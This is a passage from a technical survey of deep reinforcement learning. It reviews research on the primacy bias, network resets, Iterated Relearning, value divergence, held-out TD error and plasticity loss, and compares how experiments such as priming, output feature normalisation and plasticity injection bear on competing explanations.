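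This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the teachers' training error was at most about 0.2 per cent. Only around 100 of the 50,000 labels were wrong, so the students were in effect training on the correct answers. The experiment does show that a network with poor features can still give good answers on its training data, which is useful in reinforcement learning, where the correct answers aren't available. Restarting an agent from scratch is not a good option there, because current algorithms need data similar to what their own policy would produce, and a new policy behaves very differently from an experienced one.

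Their method, Iterated Relearning (ITER), works with agents that learn both a policy, $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a value function, $V(s)$, an estimate of the future reward from state $s$. It has five steps:

1. Train the current agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Create a student with new random weights.
3. Train the student to imitate the current agent, the teacher, on states that the teacher visits.
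4. Replace the teacher with the student.
5. Return to the first step and repeat.

The student's loss in the third step has four parts:

$$L_{\text{student}} = w_1 D_{\text{policy}} + w_2 D_{\text{value}} + R_{\text{policy}} + w_3 R_{\text{value}}$$

The first two measure how far the student (S) is from the teacher (T):

$$D_{\text{policy}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_T(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(a|s)}{\pi_S(a|s)}\Big], \qquad D_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[(V_T(s) - V_S(s))^2\big]$$

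$D_{\text{policy}}$ is zero when the two policies agree. If the teacher goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5, that state contributes about 0.37. The other two parts, $R_{\text{policy}}$ and $R_{\text{value}}$, are ordinary reinforcement learning losses for the policy and the value function, computed on the teacher's data and corrected for how likely the student would have been to take the same actions. The multipliers $w_1$ and $w_2$ start at 1 and 0.5 and fall steadily to zero, while $w_3$ stays fixed, so the student gradually moves from imitation to learning from rewards. Performance was worse without the reinforcement learning losses.

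Freezing the teacher during distillation would make the student's data stationary, but the agent would have to collect extra experience. Igl and colleagues avoided this by training both networks on the same batches while the teacher kept learning. The student's data still change, but much less than over a whole training run from scratch. A version that stored the teacher's recent data and trained the student on them later performed about as well, but needed more memory and was harder to tune.

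### How well did ITER work?

Igl and colleagues added ITER to PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a widely used algorithm that learns from an agent's recent experience. They tested it in Multiroom, where an agent has to find its way to a goal through one to four connected rooms, and the layout changes every episode. ITER increased the average return over twelve runs, with larger gains on layouts with more rooms. They suggest this is because agents learn these harder layouts later, when the effects of earlier changes in the data have built up. Training and testing used the same set of possible layouts, but there were far too many to memorise.

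ProcGen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, is a more direct test of generalisation. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game, then played levels they had never seen. ITER improved average test performance across six games, both with PPO and with IBAC, a method that limits how much information a network's representation keeps about its input. All the agents already used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so ITER's gains came on top of standard regularisation. In the game Climber, ITER improved performance on new levels but not on the training levels, as expected if the student had learned better features. In BigFish it improved both. Igl and colleagues chose games in which ordinary agents did noticeably worse on new levels, so the average gain may be smaller across the whole benchmark.

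The method depends on the teacher's data being varied enough for the student to cope once it takes over. Igl (2020), in *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that some students did slightly worse at first but recovered quickly. Igl also acknowledges that the method improves sample efficiency too little to remove deep reinforcement learning's need for large amounts of experience.

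The gains do not show that legacy features were the problem in these agents. A new student also starts with small weights and without the dead units its teacher may have accumulated, so ITER would also help if large weights or dead units were the problem. Imitation may also help by itself, since training a student on a teacher's full set of probabilities can improve test accuracy even when the data never change. Igl and colleagues avoided this complication on CIFAR-10 by giving the students only the teacher's top answer, but ITER uses the full probabilities.

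## How did early overfitting become an explanation in deep reinforcement learning?

Igl and colleagues argued in 2020 that early learning does lasting harm to reinforcement learning agents, but their best evidence for the cause came from image classifiers. Nikishin and colleagues looked for the harm in the agents themselves, and in 2022 they gave it the name still used, the primacy bias, which they define as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning ...". The term comes from psychology, where it describes people who form a judgement on the first facts they hear and give later ones too little weight. In a well-known study by Solomon Asch, readers thought better of a man when a list of his traits ran from smart to jealous than when the order was reversed.

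Nikishin and colleagues call their own definition of the primacy bias "wide-ranging". They say the bias has several causes and several harmful effects, all connected to the agent learning improperly from its early data. This breadth made the idea easy to apply but hard to refute, since almost any lasting damage that starts early in training would qualify.

They expected the damage to be much worse in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because an agent collects its own data. A warm-started classifier eventually receives the full dataset, even if its features are poor. An agent that has overfitted to its first experiences acts badly and collects poor data, which makes the overfitting harder to correct. A high replay ratio adds to the risk.

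### A hundred samples and a hundred thousand updates

Nikishin and colleagues tested how much damage reliance on early data could do by taking it to an extreme, a procedure they call heavy priming. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a policy network and a value network and by default updates both once per step. From the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks, they chose quadruped-run, in which a four-legged robot has to run. The agent collected 100 samples, made 100,000 updates on those samples alone (about a thousand times the usual number), and then returned to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

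The researchers acknowledge that nobody would train an agent like this in practice. The experiment shows that heavy early training can do permanent harm, at least on this task, but it changes two things at once. The agent trains on a tiny, unrepresentative sample, and its value network goes through 100,000 updates towards targets that it partly generates itself. The harm could come from overfitting or from a breakdown of the value estimates, and later researchers repeated the experiment to find out which.

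Nikishin and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage with the usual remedy for overfitting, a penalty on large weights. They tested eleven strengths, from 0.00001 to 1, and the primed agent did almost equally badly with all of them. They concluded that the primacy bias is a special form of overfitting that needs its own treatment. The result is also consistent with the harm not being overfitting.

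### A fresh agent with a failing agent's data

An agent might fail because the data it collected were useless. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues trained a SAC agent on the same task with nine updates per step, a milder form of over-training, and it performed poorly. They then trained the same agent from new random weights, starting with the failing agent's replay buffer. The new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible on the task.

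The data were therefore adequate, and the problem was in the old agent's networks. This is close to the comparison that defines plasticity loss, except that the fresh agent also went on to collect its own data, which got better as the agent improved. The buffer came from the agent with nine updates per step, so the experiment does not show that the heavily primed agent's data would also have been usable.

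The experiment does not show what was wrong with the old networks, because a fresh network would help whether they had legacy features, dead units, very large weights or very inaccurate value estimates. Nikishin and colleagues attribute the failure to "accumulated overfitting", which they inferred from how they had trained the agent and did not measure in the network.

### How resets work

If a fresh network can learn well from an old agent's data, an agent might do better if it replaced its own network from time to time. Nikishin and colleagues turned this into a simple procedure, which they call resetting:

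1. Train the agent as usual for a fixed number of steps, storing its experience in the replay buffer.
2. Give some or all of the layers new random weights. Do the same for the outdated copies that supply the training targets, and clear the optimiser's running averages for those weights.
3. Keep the replay buffer.
4. Resume normal training at once, with no special period of catching up, and repeat.

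They applied it to three agents. SPR plays Atari games from screen images and also trains its network to predict its own future features. SAC controls simulated robots from direct measurements of the body, such as joint positions. DrQ controls them from camera images, which it alters slightly during training to get more varied examples.

| Agent | Layers reset | Timing | Replay buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
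| SPR | The last of 5 | Three times, 20,000 steps apart | All past steps, sampled by priority |
| SAC | All | Every 200,000 steps | All past steps, sampled uniformly |
| DrQ | The last 3 of 7 | Every 200,000 steps | The latest 100,000 steps, sampled uniformly |

The number of layers to reset depends on how hard the features are to learn. Resetting only the last layer worked best for SPR, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt its performance. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that much of what SPR learns on Atari is in its features, while SAC can relearn its whole network because its inputs are already informative and it has only three layers. For DrQ, resetting one layer was slightly worse than resetting three.

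Resetting a whole network is practical with a replay buffer because the agent loses its behaviour but keeps its experience, so it does not have to explore the environment again. At 32 updates per step, it makes 96,000 updates on stored data in only 3,000 new steps. On cheetah-run, a task that SAC already handled well, each reset briefly lowered the score, which recovered within a few thousand steps. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. They conjecture that the buffer serves as a model of the world, from which a new network can quickly learn how to act. ITER, the method of Igl and colleagues, works with agents that have no replay buffer, so it trains the new network to imitate the old one. Klein and colleagues warn that full resets without a buffer risk catastrophic forgetting.

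Further tests narrowed down why resets help. Resetting the layers to their original random weights worked almost as well as drawing new ones, so poor initial weights alone did not explain the problem. Clearing the optimiser's running averages made almost no difference, because new gradients replace them within about a thousand updates. Resetting a random half of the weights was no better than resetting the last layers, and often worse. Resetting the value network helped more than resetting the policy network, possibly because DrQ learns its image features only through the value network.

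### How much did resets help?

Nikishin and colleagues tested SPR on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level. They tested SAC and DrQ on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of all runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

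| Agent | Benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k | 0.380 (0.36 to 0.39) | 0.478 (0.46 to 0.51) |
| SAC | DeepMind Control | 501 (389 to 609) | 656 (549 to 753) |
| DrQ | DeepMind Control | 569 (475 to 662) | 762 (704 to 815) |

SPR's gain is about as large as the gains earlier Atari agents made over their predecessors with new algorithms, but it varied by game. Resets more than doubled SPR's score in Demon Attack, from 1,292 to 2,778, and lowered it in Battle Zone, from 10,874 to 8,821. The intervals for SAC overlap, so its gain is less certain than the other two.

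Each figure is the agent's best result over several settings, which means that the two columns can compare different settings. SAC without resets did best with one update per step, while SAC with resets did best with nine. Results at matched settings are more informative about what resets do. These are SAC's interquartile means with ordinary one-step targets:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
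|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, every increase in the replay ratio lowered the score, but with them the score rose up to 32 updates per step, where it was more than twice as high as the ordinary agent's. At 256 updates, the agent with resets still scored respectably, while the ordinary agent learned almost nothing. At the default of one update per step, resets appeared to do harm. In a shorter version of the paper, Nikishin and colleagues suggest that an agent with so few updates may be underfitting its early data, which would leave no overfitting for resets to correct. SPR followed the same pattern, and resets raised its score by over 40 per cent at four updates per step.

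The replay ratio above which more updates hurt performance varies between tasks and implementations. *AltNet* (2025) found that SAC without resets improved on hopper-hop, a task in which a one-legged robot has to hop, as the replay ratio rose to 8 updates per step, but got worse at 32.

Noisier training targets also made resets more useful. Instead of bootstrapping after a single step, an agent can add up the rewards from $n$ steps before it uses its own estimate:

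$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n Q(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n})$$

A larger $n$ makes the target depend less on the network's estimate and more on the particular rewards the agent happened to receive. Nikishin and colleagues expected these noisier targets to make an agent overfit its early data more. Resets did not improve SPR at $n=3$ but improved it by up to 40 per cent at $n=20$. They improved SAC with nine updates per step by about 40 per cent at $n=1$ and by 50 to 60 per cent at $n=3$ and $n=5$.

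Ordinary regularisation did not help in normal training either. A weight penalty lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412 and DrQ's from 569 to 463. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered them to 219 and 492. Resets therefore do something that standard remedies for overfitting do not. Nikishin and colleagues describe resets as a form of regularisation tailored to the primacy bias, but the results would be the same if resets also repaired other faults.

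### Value estimates that collapsed or ran away

In the same paper, some DrQ agents failed because their value estimates had gone wrong in ways that do not look like ordinary overfitting, and resets fixed the problem.

In one task, the agent has to swing up a pole and receives a reward only when it gets close to the goal. With rewards this rare, a value network can settle on an estimate of about zero everywhere. For any step without a reward, the target is then $0 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0$, which the network already matches, so almost none of its data correct the mistake. Nikishin and colleagues examined the replay buffer of an agent that had failed in this way and found that about 2 per cent of its attempts had reached the goal. The agent had found the reward but could not learn from it, so they attribute the failure to optimisation rather than poor exploration. An agent with resets learned to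 do the task almost perfectly.

The other failure was value divergence, on a task in which a two-legged robot has to stand. Suppose that the largest reward per step is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. No true value can then exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the network's estimates have reached 10,000, the target for a step with the full reward is $1 + 0.99 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}901$. Because the targets are also inflated, even a network that fits them perfectly lowers its estimates by only about 1 per cent at a time. In practice, the estimates had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. DrQ trains two value networks to guard against overestimates, but this did not prevent the failure. A reset helps because a network with new random weights gives small outputs, so the next targets depend mainly on real rewards.

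Nikishin and colleagues say that both patterns occurred frequently. Some of the gain from resets must therefore come from agents whose value estimates had collapsed or diverged, though the overall scores don't show how much. Other measurements were ambiguous. With high replay ratios and large $n$, SPR had a low training loss and large weights, which Nikishin and colleagues read as possible symptoms of overfitting. Resets raised the loss and kept the weights smaller. One would expect low loss from overfitting, but weight growth is also one of the main alternative explanations. The paper became the standard reference for early overfitting in reinforcement learning, although some of its evidence also fits other explanations.

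### Resets in later agents

Resets soon became a way to get more learning out of the same amount of experience. In 2023, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues used them in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* to train agents with about ten times as many updates as usual. Their Atari agent, SR-SPR, ran at replay ratios up to 16. They reset more often at higher ratios because they reasoned that damage builds up with the number of updates, not the number of environment steps. The group included most of the people who wrote the primacy bias paper, but it explained the benefit of resets differently. In their account, networks lose the ability to learn and generalise as they make more updates, and a high replay ratio uses up this ability before the agent has collected enough data.

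*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) built on SR-SPR. Its agent, BBF, has a much larger network, makes 8 updates per environment step and resets every 40,000 updates, or every 5,000 environment steps. At each reset, it replaces all the weights in the last layers, as SPR did, but only partly changes the earlier, image-processing layers, using a version of Ash and Adams's shrink-and-perturb rule. SR-SPR mixed 80 per cent of the old weights with 20 per cent of fresh random ones, while BBF did better with an even mix. After two hours of play per game, BBF's interquartile mean on Atari 100k was above 1, which is human level. Removing the resets clearly lowered its performance. Weight decay also helped BBF, especially at higher replay ratios, whereas a weight penalty had not helped the agents in the original study.

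Schwarzer and colleagues offer two explanations for the resets. They say the benefit is quite possibly due to reduced overfitting, and elsewhere that resets probably strike a good balance between forgetting and plasticity. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) describes resets as a drastic measure that wastes computation, and notes that researchers still do not know exactly why they work.

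Performance drops after each reset, which is a problem when an agent has to act reliably while it learns. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) prevents these drops by using a group of agents, so that others can act well while one recovers. The method also solved a maze-like task that neither the ordinary agent nor the agent with plain resets could solve. The agent with plain resets kept losing its skill before it could make progress.

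Some newer network designs need resets less. *SimBa* (2024) found that a SAC agent with its redesigned network improved steadily from 2 to 16 updates per step without resets, and improved more with them, while the BRO agent failed to learn anything useful unless it reset. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a successor to SimBa that keeps its weights and features at a fixed norm. It also improved with more updates per step without resets, and resets made it slightly worse. A version without the normalisation stopped improving at high numbers of updates per step. These agents train on their early data just as intensively, so if changing the network's internal scaling can replace resets, the early data cannot be the whole problem.

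Early overfitting is still used as an explanation. *R2R2* (2026) reports that around 20 updates per step are now popular, and says that standard algorithms use only one because of overfitting. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) compared how well SAC agents fitted older and newer experience during training. The loss on the newest experience rose even with repeated resets, which the paper interprets as continued overfitting to early data. Its remedy samples old experience less often and also changes the network. However, the loss could also have risen because the network had become less trainable, and the small comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

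## Does the failure of over-trained agents come from overfitting?

When Nikishin and colleagues named the primacy bias, they did not compare errors on seen and unseen experience, so their evidence did not show whether the failing agents had overfitted. Two later groups measured these errors and reached different conclusions. One found that over-trained agents make large errors on experience held back from training, which fits the overfitting account. The other found that value estimates can be wildly wrong even on experience the agent has trained on, which overfitting would not explain.

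### Errors on held-out experience

Agents such as SAC have a policy network, called the actor, and a value network, called the critic. Both groups concentrated on the critic, which learns by reducing its temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between its estimate and the bootstrapped target.

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, asked why SAC gets worse as the number of updates per step rises. Their main test was fish-swim, in which a simulated fish has to swim to a target. They recorded the experience of one successful agent, which used resets, and trained new agents on this data instead of letting them act. The new agents received the data gradually, as if they were collecting it themselves, and made 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step.

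Li and colleagues used this setup to remove suspected causes one at a time. All the new agents had the same good data, yet those that made more updates still did worse, so poor data collection was not the whole problem. Shuffling the recording, so that early and late experience came from the same mixture, did not help either, but shuffling does not stop the bootstrapped targets from drifting.

Li and colleagues also examined actions missing from the recorded data. A critic's target depends on its estimate for the action that the current policy would choose next, which may not be in the data. If the estimate is too high, nothing in the data corrects it, and the actor learns to choose whatever the critic rates highly. They measured how much higher the critic rated the policy's actions than the recorded ones. On some tasks this gap grew as performance fell, but on fish-swim it stayed about the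 same.

The TD error on held-out experience did track performance. On fish-swim it rose with the number of updates, while the training error fell, except at 20 updates per step. Li and colleagues compared it with other measures by using each to pick one of the four update ratios, then ranking that choice by actual score. Rank 1 is best and 4 is worst, so random picks would average 2.5.

| Measure used to pick the update ratio | Average rank on fish-swim | Average rank on seven tasks |
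|---|---|---|
| TD error on held-out experience | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| TD error on training experience | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Gap between the policy's actions and recorded ones | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Error relative to the true returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |

Held-out error was clearly the best guide on fish-swim, but over seven tasks its lead was small.

Li and colleagues then used held-out error to choose between regularisers. Their method trains several agents with different regularisers on a shared replay buffer, and the agent with the lowest held-out error chooses the actions. Over 13 tasks, its average rank among seven methods was 3.15, against 3.60 for the best single regulariser. A version that selected by training error picked the unregularised agent on fish-swim and did worse, as expected if the agents were overfitting.

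Their claims are more cautious than their title, though. They say that held-out error alone cannot establish overfitting, and that untried actions may cause what looks like overfitting. Low TD error also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are right, as with the DrQ agents whose estimates settled at about zero.

### Priming again, with an eye on the value estimates

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment and tracked the critic's estimates. They used SAC on finger-spin, a simple task in which a simulated finger must spin an object. The agent collected 1,000 random samples, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then returned to normal training. This was a milder test than the original experiment, which used only 100 samples and a harder task, quadruped-run.

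More priming delayed learning for longer but did not make it impossible. During priming, the average estimate for the recorded steps started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously. Afterwards, some agents had to unlearn the inflated estimates before they could make progress. In other runs, the estimates dropped suddenly from very high to very low, and the critic's feature rank fell sharply. Some of these agents recovered once they had new data, but others got stuck. Hussing and colleagues suggest that this may explain the permanent failure in the original experiment.

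An agent that had overfitted its first 1,000 samples should have accurate values for those samples and poor ones elsewhere. Hussing and colleagues found that the over-trained agents had wrong values even for those samples, and they conclude that the critic was failing to fit the values properly rather than overfitting.

Bootstrapping complicates this argument, because a critic can closely match inflated targets on every sample and still be far from the true values. Hussing and colleagues have some evidence that their critic was not matching its targets this closely. In ordinary training on humanoid-run, with 32 updates per step, the training loss became very large when the values diverged. Part of that loss comes from the scale of the values, since missing a target of 10,000 by 1 per cent gives a squared error of 10,000.

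The humanoid-run agents also diverged at arbitrary times, not only at the start of training. An explanation based on early data does not easily account for this. Hussing and colleagues conjecture that divergence depends on how well the data cover the possible states and actions, not on how much experience the agent has.

To look for the cause, they added a term to the actor's loss during priming that kept its actions close to the recorded ones. The estimates still grew, but much less, so untried actions probably trigger the divergence. They also compared Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the squared gradient, with optimisers that keep only one of these averages. Training hardly diverged with only the average gradient, but diverged even more than with Adam when only the average squared gradient was kept. They used a smoother activation function than ReLU for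 this comparison, because with ReLU the optimiser that kept only the average gradient made the actor diverge.

The usual remedies for overfitting helped only partly. A weight penalty and dropout both reduced the divergence, and dropout recovered a good share of the final return. But in the original priming experiment, no strength of weight penalty had enabled the agent to recover.

### Normalising the critic's features

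Hussing and colleagues reasoned that very large values do most damage in the inner layers, where they produce very large gradients. A critic's inner layers turn a state and action into a vector of features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the last layer multiplies these by its weights, $w$, to give the estimate. Output feature normalisation (OFN) divides the feature vector by its length first:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\|\phi(s,a)\|_2}\cdot w$$

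Suppose that the features are (3, 4) and the last layer's weights are (30, 40). The ordinary estimate is 3 × 30 + 4 × 40 = 250. The feature vector has length 5, so OFN rescales it to (0.6, 0.8), and the estimate becomes 50. If the features grow a hundredfold, to (300, 400), the ordinary estimate rises to 25,000, but the normalised one is still 50. With OFN, the critic can therefore produce large values only if the last layer's weights are large.

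With OFN, an agent that made 100,000 priming updates started learning immediately, and its estimates were about the right size. On 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, OFN clearly improved on the ordinary agent at both 8 and 32 updates per step, and its average score at 8 was comparable to that of an agent with resets at 32. The difference was greatest on the dog tasks, in which the agent controls a simulated dog with many joints. SAC with resets did no better than random actions there, while OFN did very well with a single update per step. Since normalisation fixes this failure at the ordinary update ratio, over-training is unlikely to explain it.

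Even so, Hussing and colleagues say they challenge the overfitting explanation only "in parts". OFN did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8. Resetting the actor made up much of the difference, and resetting both networks gave the best average scores, so divergence was not the only problem. On hopper-hop, value estimates that were too low seem to have been part of the problem. SAC, like DrQ, normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. OFN with a single critic outperformed the agent with resets on that task, but a single critic made learning unstable on some others.

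Li and colleagues had already added a similar normalisation to the critic's last layer to stabilise learning, but more updates still harmed their agents, and held-out error still rose. The two groups therefore seem to have studied partly different failures. Normalisation removes the runaway growth that Hussing and colleagues found, but leaves a smaller problem that looks more like overfitting.

This reading fits the results of *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, in which SAC agents' loss on new experience rose despite resets. Those agents made ten updates per step and already used layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range. The paper's remedy multiplies a stored step's sampling weight by 0.9999 for each new step, until it reaches a floor of one tenth after about 23,000 steps. Combined with a critic that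 gains layers during training, this raised final scores by 53 per cent on humanoid-walk and 27 per cent on HalfCheetah, compared with resets alone. Because the best agent used both changes, its gain does not show how much the early data mattered.

Divergence also depends on the network. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained SAC without normalisation, using critics 2,048 units wide, eight times the usual width. They stopped a run if the critic's loss exceeded 100 million or its average estimate exceeded a million. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, with 16 updates per step, they stopped all ten runs with the wide critics, but none of the 24 runs with standard-sized networks and batches.

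At four updates per step, layer normalisation reduced the number of stopped runs from 17 out of 32 to none. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the normalised agents finished with about a third of the return of the unnormalised agents, so an agent can have stable value estimates and still learn badly.

### Held-out error can rise without memorisation

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, offer another interpretation of high held-out error. They trained SAC-based agents with critics 256 to 4,096 units wide and varied the batch size, the number of stored steps in each update. Larger batches reduced training error at every width. For narrow critics, however, held-out error levelled off or rose as batches grew, while wide critics could use much larger batches without this problem.

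In ordinary overfitting, a bigger network has more room to memorise its examples, so one would expect the gap to widen with size. Here, wider critics had lower error on both training and held-out experience. Fu and colleagues call the problem TD-overfitting and attribute it to limited capacity and moving targets. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. A narrow critic has few features, so it has to use the same ones for many different states and actions.
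2. An update that improves its estimates for one batch therefore changes its estimates elsewhere, often for the worse.
3. Some of these altered estimates then enter the training targets, so the critic starts to fit worse targets.
4. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which moves the critic more directly towards those bad targets.

They tested this with a passive critic, a second network that learned to match the main critic's targets but never supplied them. When the main critic was narrow, the passive critic had a high held-out error even if it was wide. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, passive critics with 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well. A passive critic much smaller than the main one fit less well, but its size mattered less than the quality of the targets.

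Li and colleagues relied on the same kind of held-out error, so their result does not show that the agents memorised their early data. Fu and colleagues also found that the largest safe batch size shrinks as the number of updates per step rises, so more updates can cause TD-overfitting at a batch size that was previously safe. Shuffling the data, as Li and colleagues did, would not prevent this, because the problem is in the targets. But Fu and colleagues did not run a priming experiment, and a tiny first sample may do harm in other ways.

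### Fresh weights without a change in behaviour

Resets are a blunt test of whether a network has lost plasticity, because they also change the agent's behaviour, and so the data it collects. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, designed a test that avoids this. They freeze the last layers of the network, called the head, and add two identical copies of a new head with random weights. One copy learns and the other stays frozen:

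$$\text{output} = \underbrace{h_{\theta}(x)}_{\text{old, frozen}} + \underbrace{h_{\theta'_1}(x)}_{\text{new, learning}} - \underbrace{h_{\theta'_2}(x)}_{\text{new, frozen}}$$

Suppose the old head outputs 50 and each new head outputs 3. The total is 50 + 3 − 3 = 50, as before. If training then moves the learning copy from 3 to 5, the total becomes 52. The agent keeps what it knew and learns a correction with fresh weights, and the number of trainable weights stays the same. The earlier layers continue to learn.

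They applied this to Double DQN, an agent that learns from screen images, on 57 Atari games. In Phoenix, the ordinary agent had stopped improving, and injection doubled its final score. In Assault, the agent had also stopped improving, but injection made no difference. Beyond a score of around 2,800, the agent needs an action that was useless before, so the obstacle was exploration. In Robotank, the agent was still learning well, and injection didn't help. A plateau in the score is therefore weak evidence of plasticity loss.

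The gain from injection grew with the replay ratio and the learning rate, and shrank as the network got larger. These patterns fit both accounts, because the new head, like a reset network, has no legacy features, dead units or overgrown weights. Nikishin and colleagues say they do not identify what causes plasticity loss, and they call their reading of the gains their "best interpretation". Injection preserves the old outputs, including any inflated value estimates, so its gains did not come from erasing them. This makes inflated estimates a less likely explanation in the games where injection helped. For the same reason, Nikishin and colleagues warn that injection may be a poor choice for an agent whose values have diverged.

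In a smaller experiment, they removed bootstrapping. They saved an agent's policies at 20 points during training on the game Up n Down and calculated the actual returns from the states each policy visited. A network then learned to predict these returns for one policy after another. It took longer and longer to reduce its training error, while a network with new random weights for each policy did not. Value divergence through bootstrapping cannot explain this slowdown, because the targets did not contain the network's own estimates. Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain it well either, since the network was slow to fit even its training data.

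### Which part of the agent loses plasticity?

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, used injection to find out which part of an agent causes the problem. They studied DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ. It has an actor, a critic and an encoder that turns images into features, and like DrQ, it normally trains on slightly altered images, a technique called data augmentation. Resets improved the agent markedly without augmentation, but with it they helped only slightly and sometimes did harm. Augmentation alone worked better than resets alone.

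Ma and colleagues conclude that plasticity loss occurs mainly in the critic. They first considered the encoder, because learning good features from images is hard, and replaced it with a frozen network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Augmentation still made a large difference, even though this encoder could not lose any plasticity. In the critic, the share of units with non-zero outputs was much higher with augmentation than without it, while in the encoder and the actor it followed a similar course either way. When they trained an agent without augmentation for a million steps on walker-run, injecting new weights into the critic significantly improved the agent's performance. Hussing and colleagues, however, got a sizeable gain from resetting only the actor after OFN had stabilised the critic, so the actor may matter more once the critic is stable.

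Ma and colleagues also found that they could switch augmentation off without harm after the critic had recovered its active units. If they switched it on only after a long period without it, the agent did not recover. This supports the idea that early training can do lasting damage, but they attribute the damage to the critic's bootstrapped targets. Early targets come from little data and a poor policy, so they are far from the true values and change quickly, and fitting them makes the critic lose plasticity.

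They turned this into a method that starts with 0.5 updates per step and switches to 2 once the share of active units in the critic stops changing much. On quadruped-run, its average return was 784, compared with 579 for a constant 0.5, 417 for a constant 2, and 511 for a constant 2 with resets.

Ma and colleagues also ran a priming test, with 2,000 stored steps and 100,000 updates. Priming badly damaged agents trained without augmentation but did little harm to those trained with it. Augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting, so this result favours the early-overfitting account more than the finger-spin experiment does. However, Ma and colleagues didn't report value estimates during priming, so they cannot rule out that augmentation worked by keeping those estimates stable.

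### Remedies that work for the wrong reasons

Inferring the cause of a failure from the remedy that fixes it is risky, as Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) show in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They combined three kinds of remedies for SAC: methods against inflated value estimates, general network regularisers such as weight decay and normalisation, and methods against plasticity loss, such as resets. For each kind, an agent used one of three methods or none, which gives 64 designs. They ran these designs on 14 tasks at 2 and 16 updates per step.

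Resets were the most reliable remedy at 16 updates per step. Methods designed to reduce overestimation often hurt performance when combined with another remedy, and layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than they did. Weight decay was weak alone but worked well with resets. This may help to explain why the weight penalty in the original study did not help, whereas BBF, which also resets, benefited from weight decay.

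Nauman and colleagues also measured the three problems separately, using the gap between the critic's estimates and actual returns for overestimation, the ratio of held-out to training TD error for overfitting, and indirect signs such as dormant units and gradient size for plasticity. Overestimation had the strongest correlation with performance on both sets of tasks, except on the dog tasks, where the size of the critic's gradients was the best predictor. Resets also changed the measures of overestimation and overfitting, often more than remedies designed for those problems did. The success of resets is therefore poor evidence for any one diagnosis, including the primacy bias.

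Bordne and Biedenkapp tried to separate early overfitting from value divergence by adding noise to either the agent's observations or its actions. Random errors should average out if an agent gives all its samples equal weight, but an agent that relies too heavily on early samples also learns their noise, so remedies for plasticity loss should help more as the noise grows. They trained SAC on three tasks, with five runs per setting.

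The advantage of resets grew with observation noise, as predicted. Resets also helped with action noise, but their advantage did not grow as that noise increased. Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity by how well the critic could fit its own outputs plus random offsets, so that critics with inflated estimates would not start with a much larger loss than others. Plasticity loss was greatest very early in training, and observation noise made it worse.

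In the hardest settings, though, unstable value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. On quadruped-run, the ordinary agent's estimates diverged under heavy observation noise and it never recovered. On humanoid-walk, the same noise produced no comparable overestimation. Layer normalisation mainly prevented divergence and allowed some plasticity loss, while resets addressed both problems. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, for SAC in noisy environments, keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples. On walker-run, the easiest of the three tasks, observation noise left the critics more plastic on average, and the more plastic agents scored slightly lower.

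## How do inactive units and low feature rank limit learning?

Nikishin and colleagues' network learned more and more slowly even without bootstrapping, so something other than value divergence must have changed inside it. Some units may have stopped responding to the data, or the features may have become so similar that they carry little information. Both changes are fairly easy to measure.

### How a unit dies or becomes linear

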